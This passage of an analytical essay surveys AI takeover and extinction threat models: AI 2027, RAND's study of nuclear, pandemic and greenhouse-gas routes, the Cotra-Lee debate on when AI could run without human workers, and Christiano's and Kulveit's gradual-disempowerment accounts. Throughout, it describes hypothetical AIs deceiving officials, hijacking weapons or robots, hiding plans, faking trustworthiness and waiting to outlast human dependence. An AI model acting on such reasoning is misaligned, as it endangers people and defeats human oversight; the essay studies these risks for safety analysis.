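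Most of this dispute concerns extinction. Filters and sensors would not stop officials from handing their decisions to Agent-5 in 2027. Of Buterin's proposals, only the loyal personal AI addresses that handover, and officials would need it before they came to trust Agent-5.

### What a scenario can show

Kokotajlo and colleagues present the story as their best guess, but only one of many possible futures. Lifland recalled putting the chance that the AI would have the particular goals they chose at perhaps 10% or 20%. Any story becomes less likely as it gets more detailed. If it has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole story comes true only about a third of the time. The ending could still be likely, because other stories can lead to it.

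A scenario is useful for checking whether its steps fit together. *AI 2027* describes a coherent way for people to lose control while they still do the physical work, which is a reply to anyone who thinks no such path exists. It doesn't establish that real officials would trust an AI so completely, or that an AI must wait for robots before attacking. Agent-5 can wait because nobody is about to switch it off, but an AI that expected to be shut down within a week might attack with much worse odds of success.

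The authors have revised their forecasts several times. When they published the scenario, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AI to match top experts, though their median estimates were later. They also forecast the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers. By early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for this was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. In April, Kokotajlo's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved these to mid-2028 and mid-2030, because AI coding had improved faster than they expected.

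In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace predicted in their own story. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70% to 90%. They had been most wrong about public attention to AI, which had not risen in the survey they had chosen to measure it. They also thought the mid-2026 part of the story was less accurate, since China had apparently not merged its AI projects into a national effort, and they doubted that OpenAI and Anthropic were as secure as the story had predicted.

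The latest revision is the largest step towards the original dates. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If METR is right, AI is already speeding up research by as much as the story predicted for five months later. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. A company with this AI would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without any AI.

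These forecasts concern research done on computers, and the stages with robots are still in the future. If the research advances on schedule but factories take as long to build as they do now, a very capable AI would depend on human workers for longer than it does in the story.

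## RAND's study of whether AI could cause human extinction

The AI in *AI 2027* waits until machines can replace people before killing them, to make sure it survives. In May 2025, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of RAND, an American research organisation, worked out what an AI would need in order to kill everyone in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. They arrived at a condition similar to the one in *AI 2027*, without assuming that an AI would care about its own survival.

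### The hypothesis and the method

The team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. Michael Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they thought people were too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered for an AI to wipe out. They then tried to disprove this by working through how an AI might use nuclear weapons, diseases or climate change.

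The team counted only complete extinction, so a war that killed most of humanity or the collapse of every government would not have refuted the hypothesis. They also asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try. Their negative findings therefore give no reassurance about mass harm or lasting loss of control.

A single workable scenario would have refuted the hypothesis, but failing to find one among three threats would not prove it. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) objects that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to these three. The objection is fair, since an AI much cleverer than RAND's team might think of another method. But most other methods would also have to reach people scattered all over the world, so a lot of RAND's reasoning would still apply.

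### Nuclear war, diseases and greenhouse gases

Nine countries have more than 12,000 nuclear warheads between them. Vermeer's team concluded that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched them all. People live in too many places for the explosions to kill everyone directly, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland.

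The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) describes three ways the RAND team thought AI might cause a nuclear war. A government could give AI a part in its nuclear decisions. An AI could deceive the people in charge with false messages about an enemy or false technical data. Or it could gain unauthorised control of the weapons through their computer systems. None of these requires a robot, because the missiles and their crews already exist. An official who doubted a false warning could refuse to order a launch, but nobody could undo the damage once the missiles had been used.

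The Observatory points out that RAND rated deception and unauthorised control as serious risks. RAND ruled out extinction only because it expected some people to survive a nuclear winter, so an AI with no physical control could still cause mass harm through nuclear war.

Other researchers are less confident that anyone would survive. Euronews' *Malicious use of AI may end humanity by 2100, study says* (2026) reports on a Lancet study that names nuclear war and the malicious use of AI as possible causes of extinction this century. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) adds that both remain unlikely. Malicious use means that people direct an AI to do harm, which is a different danger from misalignment.

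RAND took diseases more seriously. Even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave a large number alive:

8.2 billion people × 0.01% = 820,000 survivors

Vermeer thinks humanity could eventually recover from a few thousand survivors. To leave only 4,000, a disease would have to kill all but about one person in two million. The team thought a combination of diseases could probably come close to killing everyone it infected, and that an AI could help spread it around the world. But some communities would cut themselves off, and the AI would have to reach them too. The team could not determine whether such a pandemic was a likely extinction risk or rule it out.

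The team thought ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, because people could move as far as the poles. But some industrial gases trap much more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. According to Scientific American, a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's yearly plastic production, would make the whole planet uninhabitable. The RAND report calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis".

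The team added that it was unclear how AI would help bring this about. People could in principle make the gases without it. An AI might organise the work and hide its purpose, and workers at a chemical plant would have little reason to refuse what looked like a normal order. But production on this scale would involve many people and take a long time. Governments that discovered the plan could close the plants, though they could not easily remove the gas already in the air.

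An attacker might also combine methods, which would raise the chance of extinction. Overall, Vermeer judges that killing everyone would be very hard for an AI but not completely impossible.

### What an AI would need

The team concluded that an AI would need four things, and that its attempt would fail if it lacked any of them:

1. An objective to cause human extinction.
2. Control of key physical systems, such as chemical plants or the means to launch nuclear weapons.
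3. The ability to persuade or deceive people, and to avoid detection for long enough.
4. The ability to operate without human maintainers.

An AI could have the objective without any access to the physical world. Extinction doesn't have to be its final goal, and it isn't for the AI in *AI 2027*. The team included this requirement because none of its scenarios could happen by accident. But Vermeer thinks someone might unintentionally create an AI that meets all four requirements.

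Delegating only digital work to an AI could give it some control over physical systems. An AI that managed a chemical company's orders and schedules could direct the company's plants through the people who work there, and it might operate some of the equipment over a network. It would struggle with physical work that no connected machine can do and that people might refuse to do. The RAND report says an AI would need either human assistance or "generally capable robotics" in the disease scenario.

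An AI might also gain control of robots without anyone putting it in charge of them. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (2025), Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues describe robots as the arms and legs of a body whose brain could be an AI. Millions of robots are already in use, including driverless cars and drones, and an attacker might take physical control of many of them through a single software update.

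The most detailed attack Vermeer and colleagues describe uses hijacked vehicles and drones against the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. It would endanger about a million people and disrupt a third of America's container shipping. This could be mass harm, but it is very far from extinction. They also warn that if robots had taken over much of the repair work, trained repair workers might be scarce, so people would be slower to restore services. They recommend building robots for narrow purposes and banning the most dangerous combinations of abilities, which would limit what a hijacker could do with the robots.

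An AI can persuade and deceive people using only a computer, but hiding its plan is harder, particularly if the plan takes years and changes something people can measure. In the greenhouse gas scenario, the AI would have to hide its intentions, its actions and their effects. It might falsify a company's production records, but it would also have to falsify or explain away air measurements made by scientists in many countries.

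If people delegated only digital work to an AI, it would still depend on them for physical maintenance. To cause human extinction, it would need robots to do that work, or some way of killing everyone before the lack of maintenance stopped it.

### Why the AI would have to outlast its victims

An AI that wants to survive has a reason not to destroy what it depends on to keep running, but RAND's argument also covers an AI that doesn't care whether it survives.

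Suppose such an AI starts a pandemic. Power station workers fall ill or stay at home, the electricity fails, and the data centres stop. RAND's researchers expect that the infrastructure that AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died. Some communities have avoided the disease by isolating themselves. The AI has caused an enormous disaster, but it is no longer running and cannot go after those communities.

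If 820,000 survivors lived in groups of 100, the AI would have to find and reach 8,200 groups, including some in places with no roads or internet connection. It would need machines to do this, and would have to keep them powered and repaired until they finished.

That is still a lower standard than Ajeya Cotra's self-sufficiency, because an AI that wanted only to kill the survivors could stop once they were dead. It might run for a few years on stored fuel and spare parts and never need to build a chip factory, but it would still need robots that could do repairs and travel almost anywhere.

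Vermeer's claim that an AI would fail without this ability seems too strong. His own team's RAND report points out that a small population would be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe, so humanity might die out even if enough people survived at first to rebuild the population. An AI could therefore cause extinction after it had stopped running, although only with luck.

The greenhouse gas scenario is a bigger exception. The Sociable lists the minimum an AI would need for it: the ability to organise chemical production on a large scale, the ability to hide what it was doing, and the objective of causing extinction. The list omits the ability to operate without human maintainers, although the team's general conclusion requires it for all three threats. The omission makes sense because, if people had already released enough of the gases, the planet would keep heating after the AI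 had stopped, and there would be no survivors for it to pursue.

This is the only one of RAND's scenarios in which people might do all the physical work needed for extinction. The AI would have to get them to release the full amount before the heat disrupted the factories or anyone understood the plan. That difficulty, rather than a lack of robots, makes this route unlikely.

An AI might also keep a small group of helpers alive to maintain its servers while it hunted everyone else. If the group were smaller than the few thousand people Vermeer thinks could revive the species, it might eventually die out without the AI killing them. But so few people probably could not supply even one data centre with power and parts for long, and they would have to keep helping after everyone else was dead.

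### The Observatory's reply

The Observatory thinks RAND made a critical mistake by concentrating on how an AI could kill everyone directly. People who seize power by force rarely kill the whole population. They show enough strength to make further resistance seem pointless. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, after which the Netherlands surrendered:

1,150 deaths ÷ 9 million inhabitants ≈ 0.01%

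The Observatory argues that once an AI had control, it could cause extinction by any means and take as long as it liked. According to a reply to a reader under the post, it could order some people to kill others, or give a small group a false reason to build weapons for it. The AI might not need force to gain control if it could manipulate the media so well that people did not want to resist.

One reader complained that this "moves the goalpost", since RAND had deliberately studied only ways of causing extinction. The reader is right about the study's scope, but the Observatory's point still matters for judging the danger. An AI that controlled a working society would have power stations, repair crews and factories. It could tell people to build the robots it needed, as the AI does in *AI 2027*, and attack only when the robots were ready. The AI would still have to become able to operate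 without human maintainers, as RAND requires, but it could use human labour to reach that point.

Vermeer recommends fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most potent greenhouse gases and better monitoring for pandemics, all of which would help against human attackers as well as AI. He also supports research on AI safety but opposes stopping AI development, because people would lose its benefits. The physical safeguards would make a direct attack harder, but they would do much less against an AI that already controlled the governments responsible for them.

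The Observatory also asks why RAND expects an AI to need capable robots when it could hire people, perhaps with money stolen from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges. Strangers have already recruited people online for sabotage, so hiring people is plausible for the early steps. RAND itself accepts human assistance as an alternative to robots in the disease scenario. But hiring people would not solve the problem of killing the last survivors, because the people hired would be among them. Payment would also give people little reason to help if they understood the plan.

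### Surrender to an AI without an army

The Rotterdam example leaves out much of what made the Dutch surrender. German troops had invaded four days before the bombing and were already fighting in the city, and the Germans threatened to bomb Utrecht next. The figure of 1,150 deaths also excludes people killed in the rest of the fighting, but including them would still give a tiny fraction of the population. Leaving out the invasion is therefore a bigger problem for the Observatory than the incomplete death count.

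The Dutch also knew who was attacking them and how to make it stop, while people attacked by an AI might know neither. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four RAND exercises in which participants played senior American officials during a huge cyberattack. About a week into the scenario, the officials learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The agents had spread through the world's computer systems and gained control of robots, drones, and water and power supplies, but nobody knew their motives.

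The participants wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. Many thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to an AI that had spread so far. They wanted secure communications, backup systems for critical infrastructure, and a plan for finding and shutting down compromised machines.

Smith and colleagues assumed the AI's success in their scenario, so the exercises cannot show that a real AI could spread like this. The exercises do suggest that an AI could leave a government with few good options even before the AI had any soldiers. But that government would not necessarily surrender. An AI that wanted people to obey it would have to tell them what to do and convince them that obeying would stop the attack.

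The AI would then have to enforce its orders. In February 1941, workers in Amsterdam and nearby towns went on strike against the persecution of Jews, and German forces crushed the strike within days. An AI without troops could punish a city by cutting off its electricity or freezing bank accounts, but it could not post guards at the power station to stop engineers from restoring the supply by hand. People could also look for the AI's servers and disconnect them.

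An AI might instead get people to do the enforcing. The Germans relied on local people too, and Dutch officials and police helped deport most of the country's Jews. This supports the claim that a ruler can use one part of a population to destroy another. But those officials expected to survive, and they worked under an occupying army that could punish them. Soldiers and police serving an AI would have more physical power than the AI. They might obey because they did not know where their orders came from, or because their government trusted the AI, as in *AI 2027*. In either case the AI would have gained control through deception or trust, and the bombing of Rotterdam is weak evidence of how easy that would be.

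The German occupation also ended after five years, when Allied armies defeated Germany. If an AI controlled every country, there would be no outside army to defeat it, and its rule might last much longer. But it would first have to subdue countries far larger than the Netherlands, several of them with nuclear weapons, and any country that held out could attack its data centres. The reply under the Observatory's post gives the AI "billions of years" to carry out its plans, but it would have that time only if it kept control while it still depended on people who might turn against it.

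## The Cotra–Lee debate on how many people an AI population needs

An AI that took control while people still ran its power stations would depend on those people until machines could replace them. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine Asterisk, is between Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about driverless cars and delivery robots for years. They disagree by decades about when machines could replace those people, and they also disagree about how many people an AI population would need until then.

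### What self-sufficiency takes

Cotra (2026) proposed a new milestone in *Self-sufficient AI* because people kept arguing about whether "artificial general intelligence" had already arrived, and she thought the term was too vague to settle anything. Her test is whether AI could keep multiplying indefinitely after every human had died. It covers the chips, power plants, factories and robots as well as the AI systems.

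To stay switched on, the AIs would need robots to maintain their power supply, chips and buildings. They would also have to multiply. At first they might rewrite their code to fit more copies on the same chips, but they would eventually run out of ways to do this. After that they would need robots to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and make the wafers into chips with lithography machines, which print tiny circuits using light. They would also have to build data centres and power stations for the new chips, and replace robots that wore out.

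Over a longer period, they would need to find substitutes for materials that ran short and cope with heat and pollution from their own factories. Cotra also mentions geomagnetic storms, which are caused by the sun and can damage power grids.

Her definition depends on what work people have handed over to AI, as well as on what AI can do. If an AI could run a power station through robots but a human crew still ran it, the AI would not be self-sufficient. Cotra expects a short delay between AI becoming able to do the work and people handing it over. In Planned Obsolescence she doubts that regulation, workplace habits or physical bottlenecks would hold up automation in the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the technology was ready. She also expects a confusing period when robots do most of the work and nobody is sure whether the remaining people are still essential.

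### Killing everyone too early

Writers on AI safety forums anticipated Cotra's argument that AIs would destroy themselves by killing everyone too early. They argued that, in a takeover, killing people might be easier than building a robot industry to replace them.

Building that industry in secret would be very hard, because the industry would have to replace a large part of the world economy, and other countries could bomb the factories before they were finished. But the AI might not need secrecy if companies wanted the robots for profit and governments wanted them for defence, as they do in *AI 2027*.

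It is less clear how much industry an AI would need. If everyone died suddenly, they would leave behind warehouses of chips, cars full of motors and solar panels built to last 25 years or more. A small group of robots might use these supplies while they built something more permanent. They could also make chips by slow, expensive methods that no company would choose today.

Robots made from salvaged parts would probably be clumsier than the robots that built them, which would also be wearing out. An AI might succeed this way, but its survival would depend on a repair job that nobody had ever tried.

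Cotra thinks safety measures should not wait for self-sufficient AI, since AIs might take lasting control while they still depended on people. She still finds the milestone useful for spotting earlier takeover attempts, because an AI that tried to take over this year would probably try to become less dependent on people, and investigators could look for signs of that.

### Ten years or fifty

In January 2026, Cotra thought that AI might become self-sufficient within five years and that it more likely than not would within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

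Lee's pessimism comes partly from a forecast he got wrong. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where Starship's robots, which were little more than boxes on wheels, delivered lunches. They worked well, so he wrote that such robots might soon be everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but the robots are not everywhere. He suspects that maintenance costs and thin profits slowed the company's growth, since the robots needed no great technical breakthrough.

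He draws a similar lesson from Waymo. Its driverless taxis work, but the company still needs years to build enough of them and get permission to run them. He expects that even after somebody builds a humanoid robot with all of a person's physical abilities, producing 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable ones would take 10 to 20 years.

These examples are good evidence about ordinary companies, but they may be less relevant to Cotra's forecast because she expects much more intelligent AI to help automate the physical work. Unlike taxis, chip factories also don't have to win over city councils or the public. Lee could reply that Starship's main problems seem to have been upkeep and profit, which a chip factory's robots would face too.

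Much of the disagreement is about whether today's humanoid robots are limited by their software or their hardware. Cotra leans towards software. If she is right, better software could make robots useful soon after its release, including some already built. If the hardware is the problem, engineers will have to design better robot bodies, test them and manufacture them in large numbers.

### Hands and repairs

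Lee's first doubt about robot bodies concerns their hands. A robot can dance or do a backflip, but picking up something soft without crushing it requires exactly the right force. Human hands have many touch sensors and can make very fine movements. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, an essay that came up in the debate, Brooks points out that researchers have been trying to get robots to handle objects for over 65 years. Clara Collier, who chaired the debate, took his argument to be that robots lack even the sensors to collect the right training data about touch.

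But a robot hand may not have to copy a human one. Driverless cars have cameras that are worse than human eyes, but they make up for it with lidar, which measures distance with lasers. Collier said that some people expect other sensors to help robot hands in a similar way. Cotra wants to know whether anyone could build an excellent hand for $100 million. If so, the obstacle is cost, which usually falls as production grows.

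Lee's second doubt is about robot upkeep. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days. A human body can work for decades, and it heals a cut finger by itself. Lee imagines a robot that has to return to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn out.

A simple formula shows why this matters so much. If nobody can repair the robots, then once production has settled down:

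robots in working order = robots made per year × working life in years

A factory system that made a million robots a year would keep five million in service if each lasted five years, but only about 19,000 if each lasted a week. So production figures are little help in estimating how much work robots can do unless we also know how long the robots last or how much repairs cost.

Lee also expects machines simpler than humanoids to do most of the work. A robot arm bolted to the floor can often do 90% of a job more cheaply than a humanoid, as long as a person brings it the parts. Companies would then have little reason to pay for a robot that could do the other 10%. This is a serious problem for Cotra's forecast, because a very profitable, almost fully automated industry can still stop working when its last few people leave.

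### What chip workers know

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left their machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know things that may not be in any manual, such as which settings stop a particular machine from failing. People pick up this tacit knowledge by doing a job and find it hard to write down.

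Cotra has two replies. Because the skills are valuable, companies might train AI on this work while the experts are still doing it. Or AI might become so good at learning that it could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

They also disagree about how strong the incentive is. Lee isn't sure that replacing the workers would make a chip factory run much faster, and he assumes that companies have already automated most of its routine tasks. Cotra is thinking about building more factories. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, can't keep up with the demand she expects, and Collier added that the United States has too few trained workers for new plants. If a shortage of expertise limits expansion, an AI with that expertise would be very valuable.

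The incentive is weaker further up the supply chain. Chip factories need chemicals, spare parts and transport from thousands of other businesses, and few of those would justify a dedicated AI training programme. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to fill these gaps, much as one language model learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions at around the same time.

Tacit knowledge gives a hostile AI another reason to wait. While the experts are alive, it can watch them, question them and ask them to fix its mistakes. If it killed them first, it would have to work out what they knew by itself, with machines that might break before it succeeded.

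### People with cameras and earpieces

Cotra suggested an easier milestone, in which people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them what to do. They wouldn't need special training, because the AI would supply the expertise. A former shop assistant might repair a pump by holding each part up to the camera and following the AI's instructions.

Lee agrees that this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything. He thinks, or at least hopes, that people wouldn't put up with it. But refusing would be less effective under this arrangement, because an AI could replace an unskilled helper with almost any other adult, whereas an engineer who knows how to run a power station has some bargaining power.

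Cotra and Lee differ most over how many people the AI would need. Cotra asked whether a thousand might be enough, and explained that she was also imagining millions of robots, with people doing only the remaining odd jobs. Lee thinks that even with those robots the AI would need far more, perhaps tens of millions, though he isn't confident about the figure.

Lee's main reason is that the odd jobs are in different places. If a machine at a mine in Chile gets stuck, somebody has to be there to free it. Other people have to climb telephone poles, cut timber and crawl under buildings to connect cables. A thousand people living next to a data centre could do none of this, even if robots did 99% of the work at every site. Lee adds that if a thousand bodies were enough, an AI could use unreliable robots and keep replacing them.

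Cotra guessed that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of people, and Lee agreed, though neither had a detailed count. Cotra would like someone to map the whole AI production stack and track the number of people every year, because that number affects which kinds of takeover are possible. An AI that needed a million workers would have to control something like a country, while one that needed only a few hundred might find enough people to bribe or threaten.

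As an illustration, suppose the number today is ten million and automation keeps cutting it in half. To get down to 1,000, it has to fall by a factor of 10,000:

log₂(10,000,000 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 13.3 halvings

This would take about 13 years at one halving a year, or under seven at two. The starting figure makes little difference, since beginning with 40 million people would add only two halvings.

The steady pace is doubtful, because the last few halvings might take much longer than the first. Automating 99% of the work of ten million people would still leave work for 100,000, and getting down to 1,000 would mean automating 99.99%. Lee used the same two percentages when discussing Waymo. Ten years ago its software handled 99% of situations correctly, and nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

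Growth could also hide the progress. If the industry doubled in size while each factory and data centre came to need half as many people, the total number of workers wouldn't fall. But an AI in trouble might switch off most of its copies and keep a much smaller population running with fewer workers.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three thresholds for any industry. An industry reaches adequacy when machines could produce something without people, however slowly. It reaches parity when losing the AIs would slow it down more than losing the people, and supremacy when output would rise if the people left.

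Farming hasn't reached the first of these. Tractors and combine harvesters have made farmers much more productive, but if every farmer stopped work, the machines would sit idle and nothing would be harvested. Chess has reached the last, because a person working with a chess program can only make its play worse.

Cotra thinks AI research is very close to adequacy and wouldn't be astonished if it were already there. She expects parity perhaps two years after that and supremacy within another year. AI production, which includes the mines, chip factories and power stations, would reach these milestones later. By then she expects AIs to learn physical skills from very little data, so the main remaining task would be installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to control. Lee's example of delivery robots shows that this step can take a long time even when the technology works.

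Self-sufficiency requires slightly more than adequacy. If machines could make new chips without people, but more slowly than old chips failed, the AI population would eventually die out. Self-sufficiency requires much less than supremacy. Cotra writes that at supremacy, every country would rely on an automated military and AIs could easily take over if they wanted to.

Just above adequacy, an AI could survive without people, but it would lose most of its output by killing them, so an AI that wanted to grow quickly would have a good reason to keep them working. That reason would weaken as robots improved and disappear at supremacy.

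### The industrial explosion

Human workers could help robots replace them. *The industrial explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), an analysis for the research group Forethought, describes a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. In the first of three stages, AI directs human workers. In the second, robots do all the physical work. The third depends on nanotechnology, or building things from individual molecules, and the amount of physical labour might eventually double within days.

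The first stage closely resembles Cotra's scenario of workers with earpieces, except that people would be building an industry as well as maintaining one, as they do in the economic zones of *AI 2027*. Tom Davidson returned to the subject with the philosopher Will MacAskill in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, where they discuss whether authoritarian countries might have an advantage in this kind of growth, and whether a country could lose the race to build advanced AI but still win the industrial race.

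The start would probably be much slower than the later stages. Epoch AI estimates that the world could make about 500,000 humanoid robots a year if every suitable gearbox now in production went into them. Making 10 million a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's Texas plant. Building those factories would take roughly 40,000 people, and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000. That is a small workforce compared with tens of millions, but it excludes miners and workers at the companies that make the parts.

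Epoch AI also considered what would happen if robots suddenly became very useful at the end of 2027. It thinks the world could clearly be making 1.5 million to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 million to 10 million is plausible. The estimate assumes that ordinary people run the expansion and leaves out robots that build other robots, which would speed up the expansion later.

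On those figures, millions of humanoids could be working in the early 2030s, in time for Cotra's forecast. But the calculation assumes that robots become good enough to do most manual jobs, which Lee doubts.

### Robots in late 2026

Both debaters named signs that would change their minds. Lee would look at how many humanoid robots companies make, what the robots can do, and how much they cost to buy and repair. A rapid rise in their numbers would worry him even if the robots weren't very good, because owners could adapt their machines to suit the robots' clumsy hands. Cotra would also track the quality of robot hands and software, and how far automation of any kind had spread through the AI production stack.

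The number of humanoid robots is rising fast. Epoch AI estimates that companies made about 16,000 in 2025. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counts more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026 and expects over 50,000 for the full year. That would be about three times the 2025 figure, or a doubling about every seven months. Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) gives Counterpoint's latest count of more than 16,000 in the third quarter.

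Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, cite a Chinese industry report that puts China's shipments in the first half of the year at nearly twice Counterpoint's total for the world. The report and Counterpoint probably don't count the same machines as humanoids. Zhang (2026), in *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*, reports that the Chinese company PrimeBOT said in November that it had made its second 5,000 "personal robots" in two weeks.

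Most of these robots don't do the sort of work an AI population would need. According to Counterpoint, over 60% of those shipped in the first half of the year were for entertainment, research or collecting training data. Another 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses, which comes to about 4,000 robots. Eastmoney reports that most of the growth in the third quarter came from parks, shops and other public places.

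Another count looks better for Cotra. The research firm Smart Analytics Global, cited in TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*, classes over 70% of shipments in the same period as industrial or commercial. But "commercial" may include robots that greet shoppers.

Humanoid robots are still slower than people in factories. The Chinese manufacturer UBTech told the Financial Times in January that its Walker S2 was 30% to 50% as productive as a human, and only in tasks such as stacking boxes and checking quality (Ngo 2026, *Humanoid robots only half as efficient as humans*). The company is aiming for 80% by 2027 (Jacobs, *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans*).

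A slow robot can still be useful if it works long hours. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, notes that the Walker S2 can change its own battery and work almost continuously. If UBTech's figure describes output per hour, a robot that worked three eight-hour shifts would do between 0.9 and 1.5 times as much in a day as a person who worked one. People would still have to do the tasks it couldn't manage.

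There is less evidence about repairs, which matter most to Lee. BMW Group used Figure 02 humanoids at its factory in Spartanburg, South Carolina, for ten months, much longer than the few days Lee imagined for a prototype. But BMW ran the trial with the robot's maker, so it is weak evidence of what upkeep would cost an ordinary customer. Li (2026) says in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1* that the industry has shown it can build robots in large numbers and must now show that they work reliably and cheaply enough to be worth buying.

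Robot hands have improved, at least in demonstrations. The company 1X's NEO robot now has hands with a sense of touch and 25 degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving. Koetsier, in *Neo’s amazing new hands*, describes them picking up coins and tiny screws, zipping a jacket and plugging in a USB-C cable. A hand from another company, Genesis AI, can crack eggs and wrap tape around wires.

Ordinary workplaces have been slower to adopt them. Koetsier's *These Robot Hands Can Literally Make You An Egg Scramble Breakfast* quotes Tyler Habowski, co-founder of the robot-hand company Kyber Labs, as saying there were "literally zero robot hands deployed right now doing routine work". Habowski presumably meant hands with fingers, since factories have used simpler grippers for decades. Epoch AI reports that better software has allowed robots with simple grippers to do very precise work, which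 gives some support to Cotra's view that brains matter more.

Forecasts for the end of the decade fall between the two debaters' expectations. IDC (2026), a market research firm, expects shipments of more than 510,000 humanoid robots in 2030, about ten times this year's number. That would be rapid growth for most industries, but far too few robots to replace tens of millions of workers. It is also well below what Epoch AI thinks factories could produce if robots became truly useful.

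Automation has also begun to reach chip factories by this route. MERICS reports that the American chipmaker Texas Instruments has bought Walker S2 robots for its plants. Its chips are simpler than those that run advanced AI, and the purchase alone doesn't show whether the robots have replaced anyone. To find out how far the number of essential people has fallen, someone would have to do the count Cotra asked for, from the quartz mine to the power station.

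## Gradual disempowerment while people still do the work

The number of human workers an AI population needs matters most if those workers have to stop an AI from seizing power. But people might lose control of their future without any AI attacking them. Companies, governments and ordinary people could hand one decision after another to AI because it is faster or cheaper, until the results no longer serve people.

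### Christiano's two failure stories

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) tells two stories of this kind. The first is about goals that are easy to measure. Software can learn by trial and error how to get Bob to vote for Alice, because it can check whether he did. It can't learn that way how to help Bob work out whether Alice would create the society he wants, because nobody can quickly check the answer.

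Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects AI to get much better at achieving goals that are easy to measure than goals that are hard to measure. A police force might tell its AI to reduce complaints and make people feel safer. At first the AI does this by preventing crime, but eventually it hides police failures and discourages people from complaining. Investors who want to use their money to do good end up with advisers who convince them, wrongly, that they are succeeding.

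For a while people notice these problems and choose better measures. But the corrections become too complicated for people to work out, so they hand that job to AI as well. Most people are still getting richer, any country that slows down falls behind its rivals, and there may be no moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

Gradual disempowerment does not require robots. Police officers could still walk the streets and builders could still put up whatever investors paid for, but they would find it harder and harder to tell what their work was achieving.

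The second story comes closer to an attack. Developers train an AI by trying many patterns of behaviour and keeping those that score well. An AI that wanted influence would score well, because doing a good job would get it more responsibility. Testing AIs for trustworthiness might only select those best at seeming trustworthy. These AIs behave well until society relies on them so heavily that it could not recover if many failed together. Then a war, cyberattack or natural disaster starts a chain of failures, and the AIs stop cooperating because they now have more to gain by holding on to influence.

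Christiano also describes a quieter version, in which military leaders give an order and nothing happens. He assumes that armies, police forces and bureaucracies have become more automated by then. If the soldiers were still people, a general could drive to the barracks and talk to them. So this version depends much more on AIs having physical control than the first does, unless the AIs can confuse human soldiers about which orders are real.

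In a 2021 interview with AXRP, Christiano said that after people had delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI "employees", they would eventually be unable to reverse the change, because almost all the work in the world would be done by AIs that opposed reversing it. This reason would apply less if people still drove the trucks and repaired the power lines.

### Why institutions serve people

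Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control even if no AI sought power. They think economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well largely because these systems need people to function. People also steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company. AI could weaken both kinds of influence by replacing people.

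The paper's example from the economy is a cup of coffee. A customer can buy one because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn a living, and because the customer has earned money too. About 60% of American output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. If AI did the work, workers would earn much less, and companies would have less reason to make what workers wanted. AI would also make more of the decisions about hiring, investment and suppliers.

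States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. Some governments funded by oil are less responsive to their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of a government funded by taxes from AI companies. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse an order or let a hated government fall, but automated weapons and surveillance would make their refusal matter less.

Culture has depended on people because ideas have needed human minds to spread, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AIs wrote, recommended and passed on most of what people read, a harmful ideology could keep spreading however badly its followers were doing.

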